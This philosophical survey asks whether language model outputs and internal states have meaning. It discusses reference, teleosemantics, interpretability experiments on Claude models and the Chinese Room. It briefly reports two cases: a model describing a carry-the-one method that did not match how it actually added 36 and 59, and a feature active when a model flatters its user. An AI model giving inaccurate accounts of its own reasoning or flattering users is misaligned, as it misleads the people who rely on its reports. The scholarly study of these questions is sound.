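- **The reader.** They consider this the most promising option, but it may give meaning to too many things. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came the night before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

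The objection about the makers is weaker than it looks. The same coin tester can detect quarters in the United States and quarter-balboas in Panama, so it isn't odd that people's different purposes can give two identical devices different content.

A defender of bibliotechnism could also say that a description gives the new name its reference. On Kripke's account, people can introduce a name by stipulating that it refers to whatever fits a description, and Koch thinks that a model could in principle do this. If the model writes "Call the taller tower Orrin", the familiar words inherit their meanings and together pick out the tower. It remains unclear whether the sentence can introduce a name if nobody intends it to, but once a reader adopts "Orrin" as a name for the tower, somebody has that intention.

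The defender could therefore say that a coined name refers to nothing until someone adopts it, and keep the rest of the theory. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to denying that coined names are meaningful. But then "Orrin is two lines taller than Pell" would be neither true nor false while it sat unread on a screen. This is a little like saying that the surveyor's map represented nothing while it was in the drawer, though the claim about the map is harder to accept because the surveyor had intended it to represent the valley.

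### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that even the familiar words in a model's output mean nothing. Their premises are that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models cannot have these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she is looking at the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement seems false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment, so her intention helps determine what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word, because any sound or mark could belong to countless possible languages and a speaker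 must be following the conventions of one of them. Sita can do this without thinking about the conventions, as long as a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model's software breaks text into fragments and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. That is true of the model's input, but the later layers combine each fragment with the words around it, so the activations for "bat" can differ between the two texts. They also argue that training only teaches a model to predict fragments, so any beliefs it had would be about fragments. But the Othello network was trained only to predict moves, and it still came to use the state of the board. These replies show that the way a model receives text and the task it learns are not enough to rule out intentions, though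 not that it has any.

If a language model's output is meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give it "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. You take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. On their view, nothing makes your reading the correct one, but you may still learn something true from it.

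Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. They deny that a language model preserves meaning in the same way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. The community's members happen to write exactly the texts that English speakers write. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on the English speakers' texts. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns in text and not to its intelligibility.

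But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, and photocopies still have meaning. It seems more natural to say that the copy of the English* page is in English*, and that the second model's output is too. Unlike a language model, a photocopier keeps an author's sentences whole. But if that difference mattered, "Plato was born in 1564" would mean nothing when the name-swapping program produced it. It is more plausible that the program has produced a false sentence about Plato.

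Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument about particular sentences. "Bat" inherits two meanings from the training text, and if a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, there may be no fact about which meaning applies. They make a similar point about "Malik is quite tall", which could be true if Malik is being compared with other five-year-olds but false if he is being compared with people in general. Surrounding text can often settle such questions, as it did in the answer about flying mammals.

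### Chains of use

Koch describes a woman called Martha who has lived for years on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She can now ask who Obama is, or repeat the claim to others, and she will be talking about Obama even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. On Kripke's account, she refers to him because her use of the name belongs to a chain of speakers that goes back to the people who named him. Koch argues that training text can connect a language model to the same chains. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen similarly argue that the words in training text are more than bare shapes because their histories connect them to things.

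In a well-known 2020 argument, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might learn to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but they held that it would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect the word to coconuts. Koch replies that the ability to make this connection is the wrong test for reference. Martha refers to Obama even though she could not pick him out of a crowd. The octopus example may still be relevant to what it takes to understand a word. Bender and Koller's argument was about systems that learn from text alone, whereas many current models also learn from images.

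Kripke also thought that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the person she heard it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark has not joined the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that their design can take the place of this one, because engineers build them to go on using words as the training text uses them.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not by itself determine what the word refers to. The history of "water" leads back to samples of H₂O, but all those samples also contained oxygen, so the history alone cannot explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen. This is a good objection to explaining by history alone how a word first gets its reference, and it resembles the problem of why a state means *cow* and not the image of a cow on the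 retina. But the reference of "water" does not have to be settled again when a model writes the word. English speakers had settled it before anyone trained the model, and even a photocopier, which has no intentions, can pass on a word's reference.

Shared names are another problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the suggestion that a name in a model's output refers to its main source in the training data. If so, when a chatbot tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score, the name "Muhammad" in its output might refer to Muhammad Ali. But Koch also allows a chatbot to take a name's reference from the conversation, so the name can refer to the customer if he has given it.

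On Piantadosi and Hill's account, which doesn't rely on chains, a word's meaning depends on how the concept behind it is related to other concepts, and a language model can learn such relations from text. The best examples are words like "and". From "It is cold and it is wet" we can infer each part, and from the two parts we can infer the whole. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on can have the same structure without meaning "and". The railway levers that obeyed Othello's rules raised the same difficulty. The relations would have to hold between meaningful sentences, and the history of the words could supply that meaning.

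### What the designers intended

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects Koch's chains but thinks that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false. In Wheeler's view, training uses people's posts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what the philosophers meant. Wheeler thinks the output is meaningful because the designers built the system to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can state a truth for the same reason, although it intends nothing.

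Wheeler also describes automatic e-mails that a bank sends to an address shared by a father and son, both called Samuel. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind when a message for "Samuel" goes out. But the name refers to one of them, because a customer filled in a form and the bank set up a system to write to its customers.

The designers' purpose explains why a false answer is an error, much as the owner's purpose explained why accepting a slug was an error for the coin tester. But it cannot explain on its own why the names ChatGPT writes refer to particular people, because the designers have never heard of most of those people. They can make its uses of "Botticelli" refer to the painter only because other people already use the name for him. Wheeler accepts that the output's meaning depends on people having written the training text intentionally. If a copy of ChatGPT formed by accident,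 as Swampman did, it would not state truths. Wheeler's view therefore also relies on inherited meaning, though in a different way from Koch's.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls Koch's strategy of relying on Kripke's picture needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words. Koch defends the Kripkean account in a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

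In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that the question is whether the words language models produce have content. Grindrod thinks much of the debate has started from the wrong theories, because people have asked whether the models meet the conditions for having contentful mental states. Words depend on a language that already exists, so Grindrod applies theories of linguistic content, including Millikan's. On her theory, words have functions in the same way as blueprints do. People keep saying "rain" because it has helped them tell one another about rain, and a model that writes "rain" continues that history of copying. A model could therefore produce meaningful words without having a mind.

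### Yesterday's English and a printed map

The theories that allow a language model's output to be meaningful mostly agree about ordinary sentences, but they can disagree when usage changes. Suppose all English speakers agreed to swap the words "left" and "right". A chatbot trained on older text would go on giving directions as before, and a visitor who followed them would turn the wrong way. The directions are correct in the older English if the words keep their inherited meanings, but wrong if their meaning depends on the purpose of a company that offers the chatbot to current speakers. Either way, the answer depends on what people mean or intend, and nothing inside the model has changed. The content of its text is therefore derived, at least where the model has not coined a name.

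Something can produce text with derived content without representing anything itself. If a press prints maps of Ashby, Barton and Corley from a plate that has Corley's dot in the wrong place, every copy will be wrong about Corley. But the press has made no mistake, because it has no state that represents where Corley is. Likewise, a chatbot's sentence about Corley can be meaningful and true even if the model has no such state.

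The sentence also does not show that the model lacks a map. Suppose two programs both print "Corley is 25 km from Ashby." One copies the sentence from a gazetteer, and the other calculates the distance from the stored positions of the towns. A traveller learns the same thing from either program and cannot tell from the sentence which one has a map.

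## The internal states of large language models

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" could work like either of the two programs that print the distance to Corley. It may have stored a similar sentence from its training text. Or it may first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. If so, something inside it should stand for Texas, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

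Early evidence for such states came mainly from probes. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. A probe shows only that the information is present, so later researchers have relied more on interventions. Some of the most detailed studies come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and can change their activations directly.

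### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They labeled features by looking at the passages of text that activated them, then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

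For the question about Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The substitute only approximates the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this result in the original. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for capitals left the Texas features largely unchanged.

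The model also had a shortcut that skipped the Texas step, so it seems to work partly like the program that copies and partly like the one that calculates.

Other features stood for a word that the model had not yet written. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to fit. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

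These features have directive content, since the line satisfies them by ending with the right word. It is less clear whether they are about only the word or also the animal, because in one poem, activating the "rabbit" features produced a line that ended with "a timid hare".

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. They also could not have relied on the model's own account of how it worked. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

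### Counting the characters in a line

Many texts in a model's training data have lines of limited length. To predict where a line ends, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line contains, although the model receives words and fragments of words as numbers that don't indicate their length. Suppose lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs 10, including the space and full stop. Only 8 characters remain, so the model should start a new line.

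Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that indicate how many characters the current line has so far. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells, since each responds to a limited stretch of the line, as a place cell responds to a patch of floor. The average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Neighbouring counts have similar activations, so this is a structural correspondence, but it is less tidy than a ruler's because some counts that are far apart have more similar activations than counts that are closer together.

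Later parts of the model use this count. Some compare it with the length of earlier lines and respond when the end is near, and others check whether the next word will fit. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count without changing the text. If μ(*c*) is the average activation at a count of *c*, they replaced the activation *a* at the 42nd character with

*a* − μ(42) + μ(*c*).

Changing the count changed the model's prediction about whether to start a new line. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on its predictions only where a line break should come next.

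Gurnee and colleagues also made the model miscount by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a point from which to start counting afresh. Parts of the model that normally respond to the previous line break also responded to the "@@", and this disrupted its prediction of the next break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs that occur in code.

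The case for calling the count an error depends, as with the frog and the pellet, on what the state helps the system do. Training rewarded the model for predicting line breaks, and the length of the line explains its success better than the number of characters since the last line break *or* "@@". On the second reading the count would be correct, but that content would not explain why the model then breaks the line in the wrong place.

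Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles uncertainty about the count or how it estimates the line width from several earlier lines. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of content inside a language model. The content is about text, which the model receives directly, whereas it has no direct contact with Texas.

### Unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a way of finding states by the words they tend to make a model write. The researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

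*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer).

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, apart from a rescaling step. A high score means that the activations tend to make the model write that word in many contexts, even if it does not do so in the current one.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in its middle layers. Researchers then replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the corresponding "ant" component, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such a swap made the new answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

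To check whether the "ant" component already contained the number 6, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

The researchers also tested whether one state could serve several purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the method may fail to find its states for them. The method works only for concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results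 are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

A model can have more than one state that carries the same information. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the component for "Spanish" in its activations with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so something else in the activations must have carried the information about the language for that task. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally without the states this method finds, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

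The method picks out states by the words they tend to produce, but the swap is evidence that the "spider" state is more than an instruction to write "spider". It made the model write the number of legs an ant has, rather than "spider" or "ant".

### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on the same way of representing the world as they grow larger and more capable. They argue that this happens even if one model learns from text and another from images, because both approximate the same underlying reality.

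To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and compare the relations among the resulting activations. Comparing the models unit by unit makes no sense, because the seventh unit in one has no special connection with the seventh unit in the other. Landau and Keren (2026) describe one method, kernel alignment, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. If both models have similar activations for a cat and a dog, and dissimilar ones for a cat and a lorry, their tables match in that respect. Another method uses only each input's nearest neighbours. If researchers list the ten inputs most similar to the cat in each model, and six appear on both lists, the overlap is 60%.

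Two lists of ten drawn at random from 1,000 other inputs will share 0.1 items on average, an overlap of 1%. Chance can affect the full tables much more. Activations in a large network consist of thousands of numbers, and random activations of that size tend to be about equally dissimilar to one another, so two tables can look alike even if the networks have learned nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Landau and Keren report that Gröger's team proved that the number of possible chance correlations grows with model size, and that much of the apparent convergence disappeared after the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) add that the correction largely removes the growth in a standard form of kernel alignment, but not the growth in neighbour overlap. Larger models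 therefore do seem to be more alike in which inputs they represent as most similar. But Shi and colleagues point out that the original hypothesis is about a much stronger kind of convergence than neighbour overlap can show.

Landau and Keren argue that even strong convergence would not determine what the models represent. Suppose the same state occurs in two models in response both to dogs and to horses in poor light. The models match equally well whether the state means *dog* or *dog or horse in poor light*. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Two copies of the misprinted map agree with each other, but both put Corley in the wrong place. Models that learn from much the same human texts could likewise share people's mistakes.

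Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They recommend finding out what a state represents by asking how it contributes to success and failure in a task, and how later parts of the system use it. The study of line length did much of this without comparing models.

### From features to propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of principle that most theories use to assign content. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. According to use principles, it represents whatever the resulting processing and behaviour are directed at. Probes rely on information principles, while interventions rely mainly on use principles. Information principles work well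 for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use principles work better for those concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two.

The Texas features fit both principles, because text about a Texan city activates them and they lead the model to name the Texan capital. The labels of some other features are more doubtful. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers notes that a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so this feature may accompany flattery without representing it, as a blush accompanies embarrassment.

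Even a state that clearly stands for Texas is not true or false on its own. It has to combine with other states to represent something that is, such as that Dallas is in Texas. Chalmers therefore wants to identify whole propositions, and also the system's attitude to them. If a model has active states for killing and for humans, they might represent that it should kill humans or that it should not. A state might also represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. The first is descriptive content and the second is directive content, and a list of active features does not reveal which one the model has.

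Researchers have made some progress on whether models represent propositions. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues, who first trained probes to detect names and countries in a model's activations. Another probe detected which name went with which country, so together the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Other researchers edited a model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if it represented the tower as being there. But other teams found such edits fragile. For example, the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit may have changed how the model continued certain phrases without giving it a general representation of the tower's location.

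Chalmers holds that assigning propositions to a system need not imply that it has a mind. He proposes a broader category of "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its goal of reaching a different one. He leaves open whether a language model's attitudes are about the world or mainly about words, calling the question tricky, but he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

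### The world or only the text

The Texas features have only ever responded to Texas through what people wrote about it, so they might represent the state itself or only a pattern in texts that mention it. At least some such features are not tied to a particular word. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active each time. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, and the model gave an opposite of "hot" in each language. But the shared features might still represent only a pattern common to texts in all three languages.

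Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors, or lists of numbers, that make up a network's activations could refer to things in the world and not only to other vectors or words. They call this the vector grounding problem and propose two conditions for solving it. First, a model's states need a causal connection to the things they represent, which human writing can provide. For example, surveyors measured the distance between Ashby and Corley, someone wrote it down, and training on the text changed the model. Second, the states must have the function of tracking those things, because a state can carry information about the towns without being supposed to represent them accurately. The second condition follows theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's.

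It is harder to show that a language model meets the second condition. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, rewards it only for predicting text. Suppose every training text that gives the distance from Corley to Ashby repeats a gazetteer's misprint, 22.5 km instead of 25 km. A state that leads the model to write "22.5" helps it predict those texts. If the state's function is only to track what people write, the state is not in error.

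Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training can still sometimes give a state the function of tracking the world. For example, a model that had read only two of the distances between the three towns on the map, and the angle between them, could calculate the third distance and so predict a sentence it had never seen. It would succeed because its states matched the positions of the towns. If training preserved those states for that reason, they could count as being about the towns under a theory that ties content to past success. The model would then be wrong about Corley if the misprint threw off its calculation, even if its answer agreed with every text it had read. Whether a particular model does this depends on how it produces its answers, which its accuracy alone doesn't show.

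They see a clearer source of such functions in training on human feedback. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer true ones, so this training can preserve states because they help the model get facts right. It also seems to change more than a model's choice of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after its later stages of training. Words for reactions such as safety concerns scored highly while the model was still reading a user's message, but only after those stages. This change does not show that the model's states now have the function of tracking the world, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. A rater who looked up Corley in the same gazetteer would approve of "22.5 km".

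Developers can also train a model by checking its answers automatically. Chalmers mentions reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and notes that training can reward steps evaluated as successful. In mathematics, an automatic check need not depend on what a rater finds convincing, so it gives a better reason to say that a model's states have the function of getting the mathematics right. This reason is weaker in the Corley case, because if the answer key came from the gazetteer, training would again reward the model for writing "22.5".

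Tools could make a more direct connection. Suppose developers let the model send a delivery van from Ashby to Corley along a straight road, and reward it only if the van has enough fuel to arrive. With fuel for 22.5 km, the van stops 2.5 km short. If training then changes the state that the model uses to estimate the distance, it does so because of where Corley is, regardless of the distance given in the gazetteer. Being able to send the van would not be enough, because if the model never learned from the result, the van would keep running out of fuel at the same place.

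## Is a trained network's content its own or its makers'?

Nobody at Anthropic designed the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that count the characters in a line. Training produced them, and researchers found them afterwards. Training kept them because they track the length of the line, which helps the model predict line breaks. If the model's users all agreed that these features stood for the price of wheat, the model would still use them to decide where to break lines, and "@@" in the text would still make it break some in the wrong place. The features' content therefore seems to be original.

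This argument relies on a theory that ties content to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of such theories usually hold that a thing's function is what natural selection "or some other similar process" selected it for. Training therefore has to be similar enough to natural selection, and Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that it is. An animal's traits affect how many offspring it has, and so which traits become common. Similarly, a network's outputs lead to feedback, which determines which combinations of weights stay and which change. In both cases something persists because of its effects, and Butlin thinks this gives it the function of producing those effects.

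An example in Butlin's paper on agency also bears on content. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Suppose that one pattern of its activations correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve weights that lead from the pattern to the answer "panda". Dretske's account of the jay that learned to avoid monarch butterflies has the same structure. Yet according to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. This argument is hard to apply to AlexNet, because the network acquired the panda pattern by learning even though people built it.

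The argument from training addresses whether a network's content belongs to it or to its makers, but leaves open what that content is. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to an algorithm that represents words as lists of numbers, and concludes that the lists describe the contexts in which words appear. Such content could be original even though it is only about text.

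### Choosing the goal and choosing the content

One objection is that people choose the training data and the measure of error, so any function that training gives a state is borrowed from them. Oreffo (2019), in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, defines a representation's content as derivative if another representation's having content is at least part of what makes it represent. An engineer's plan for a network is a representation, so the objection succeeds if the plan is part of what makes the network's states represent what they do, but not if it only helped cause those states.

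When a herding dog sees a sheep go behind a wall and runs round to the other side, something in the dog's brain represents where the sheep is. The shepherd who bred the dog chose the goal of herding and which dogs to breed, but he did not decide what any state of the dog's brain would represent.

A self-adjusting thermostat is different. Suppose it learns how long a house takes to warm up, so that it can light the furnace in time for breakfast. The house determines the value of the number the thermostat stores, which might be 40 minutes in October and 90 in January. But an engineer chose what the number is about when she set aside a place in memory for warm-up times and wrote the program that uses the number as a warm-up time. The features that count characters are more like the state of the dog's brain, because nobody set aside a place for them.

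Mistakes in training also show that a network's content can differ from what its maker planned. Suppose an engineer means to train a network on bus routes in Lisbon but accidentally loads the Manhattan taxi routes. If training produces patterns that correspond to street corners, those corners will be in Manhattan, and we will have to mention them to explain why the network predicts one turn and not another. Although her plan caused the training, the data she loaded determined what the network's states track.

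Butlin points out that methods of learning also have functions, which come from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. This does not show that any function a state acquires through a designed method belongs to the designer, because the jay did not create its own ability to learn either. If a method's outside origin made content derived, the jay's content would be derived from natural selection. That is true only in Dennett's wide sense of "derived", which does not require the source to be anyone's thoughts.

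*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, develops a stronger version of the objection. It defines an AI system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. A component has the function of doing something if that is how it contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody knows the component exists. Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but on this account forming them was still the minerals' function, because that was how the minerals made the concrete last.

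If deployment functions fix content, a state's content can change when only the users' purposes change. Suppose a model has learned the gazetteer's misprint, so one of its states puts Corley 22.5 km from Ashby instead of 25 km. The state is wrong if people use the model to answer questions of fact, but right if the last copy of the gazetteer has burned and a librarian uses the model to find out what the gazetteer printed. The abstract argues that this approach suits researchers who study the insides of models, because they want to know how components help or hinder the tasks people now use the models for.

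That is a good reason to recognise deployment functions, but researchers also need to know what training rewarded. Someone who uses a model to write prose may have no interest in records of changes to computer code, but she would need to know that the training data included them to explain why "@@" disrupts the model's line breaks. A state can have one function from training and another from use. If they conflict, only the content that comes from use is borrowed from the people who use the model. The model's count of characters would keep its function from training even in a copy that nobody deployed.

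The objection still has some force where training doesn't determine what a network represents. For example, training left open whether the Othello network represented discs or railway levers. If the railway engineers' purposes determine which it represents, that part of its content is derived from those purposes.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument, published in 1980, is about computer programs in general. Suppose a woman who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass her questions written in Chinese. She looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes in reply, and passes them back. Her answers are so good that the people outside think she understands Chinese, but she doesn't. Searle held that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

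Some of Searle's early critics replied that the room lacks a connection to the world. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motors, so that the computer's symbols would be linked to the things the robot saw and handled. Searle answered that they had conceded his point by adding something to the program. He also denied that the addition would help. Suppose the woman works inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and passing back some that drive the motors. She doesn't know this, and she understands no more Chinese than before.

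Searle's answer is convincing about the woman, but the robot's states might have content that she knows nothing about, just as no single place cell understands where the rat is. Suppose a certain symbol comes in whenever there is a wall ahead, and the rulebook then makes the robot turn. If a camera fault produces that symbol in an open field, the robot turns for no good reason. We could explain this by saying that the symbol falsely represented a wall ahead. Searle could call this as-if intentionality, but he would need a reason that does not depend on what the woman understands.

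He is right, though, that sensors and motors are not enough for original content. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building intelligent machines without the usual internal models of the world. One of his robots, Allen, steered by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing it away. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, points out that Allen's makers had designed this as part of its control system. If Allen's sonar states represented obstacles, they did so because somebody had given them that function, as with the strip in a thermostat.

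Someone who thinks training produces original content can agree with Searle that a program's rules do not give its symbols content. They base their argument on the history of a system's states, not just on the rules it follows. Searle's room lacks that history because someone wrote the rulebook in advance.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that training does not supply meaning either. A model trained on grammatical nonsense would still write fluently, so fluency shows only that the model has learned statistical patterns. The point about fluency seems right, but true texts contain patterns that nonsense lacks. For example, true distances between towns are consistent with one another, whereas training on random distances would not tend to preserve states that match the towns' positions.

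### Is consciousness the source of content?

According to some philosophers, only conscious states have original content. Oreffo describes one reason this view is attractive. When you look at a round plate held directly in front of you, it seems impossible for your experience to feel exactly as it does but represent the plate as square. So how the experience feels seems to be enough to give it content, whatever its causes or functions.

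Terence Horgan and George Graham extend this idea to unconscious states. In their view, conscious experiences have definite contents, which serve as anchor points, and a person's other states have whatever contents together with these make the most rational whole. They are fairly optimistic that only one set of contents will fit. Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici also trace original content to consciousness. If these philosophers are right, a network without experiences has no anchor points, and we cannot say whether a network's content is original until we know whether it is conscious.

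Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, replies that scientists do not assign content in this way. To explain how Tunisian desert ants forage, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel credited them with a representation of their current position. He based this on how the ants behave in the desert and when they succeed or fail, not on any experiences they might have. Horgan and Graham make their claim only about people, but Egan points out that people probably share many mechanisms of perception and movement with other animals.

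Experience also probably cannot determine content completely. For Jones, looking at a schmorse is just like looking at a horse, so what his experience is like cannot determine which animal it represents. A defender of the view could reply that the experience represents only an animal of a certain appearance, but then something else has to explain how Jones can think about horses in particular.

Consciousness is not sufficient for every kind of meaning either. Krzanowski imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs deliberately, but they mean nothing to her. Horgan and Graham could accept this, since her experience still represents the shapes on the page. But the example suggests that discovering a language model was conscious would not show what its features for Texas represent.

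### Nothing at stake

In 1979 Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that people understand ordinary language partly because things matter to them. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) similarly ties a connection with the world to an organism's concerns. The paper argues that teleosemantics owes its credibility to animals without language, which natural selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force when philosophers apply it to systems selected for producing adequate language.

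Butlin's distinction between functions and goals shows that machines differ in this respect. A system called DQN learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, it estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect from then on. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

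where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the original estimate was 2, the action earned nothing, the best next action has an estimate of 5, and *γ* is 0.9. The result is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the estimate goes up even though the score has not changed.

DQN can therefore learn to take an action because of what that action makes possible later, and Butlin counts this as having a goal. AlexNet has functions but no goals, because its answer about one picture does not affect which picture comes next. Butlin says the same about language models trained only to predict text. To acquire goals, they would need training in which their outputs affected their later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

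A system can have a goal in this sense without caring about it, and there is no reason to think that DQN minds losing. But it is not clear that content requires goals or caring. AlexNet has no goals, yet its panda pattern can be wrong about a picture of a badger. On Shea's account, a learned function also need not help an animal survive, as when a rat presses a lever for brain stimulation. Cojocariu's objection is more serious for content about the world, where the vector grounding problem arises, than for content about text.

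Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model's sentences are not commitments of its own. Someone who promises to send a van by noon takes on a commitment, and other people can hold her to it. Keshet holds that a language model only maps inputs to probabilities in a way it has learned from data, and that its apparent intentionality is derived.

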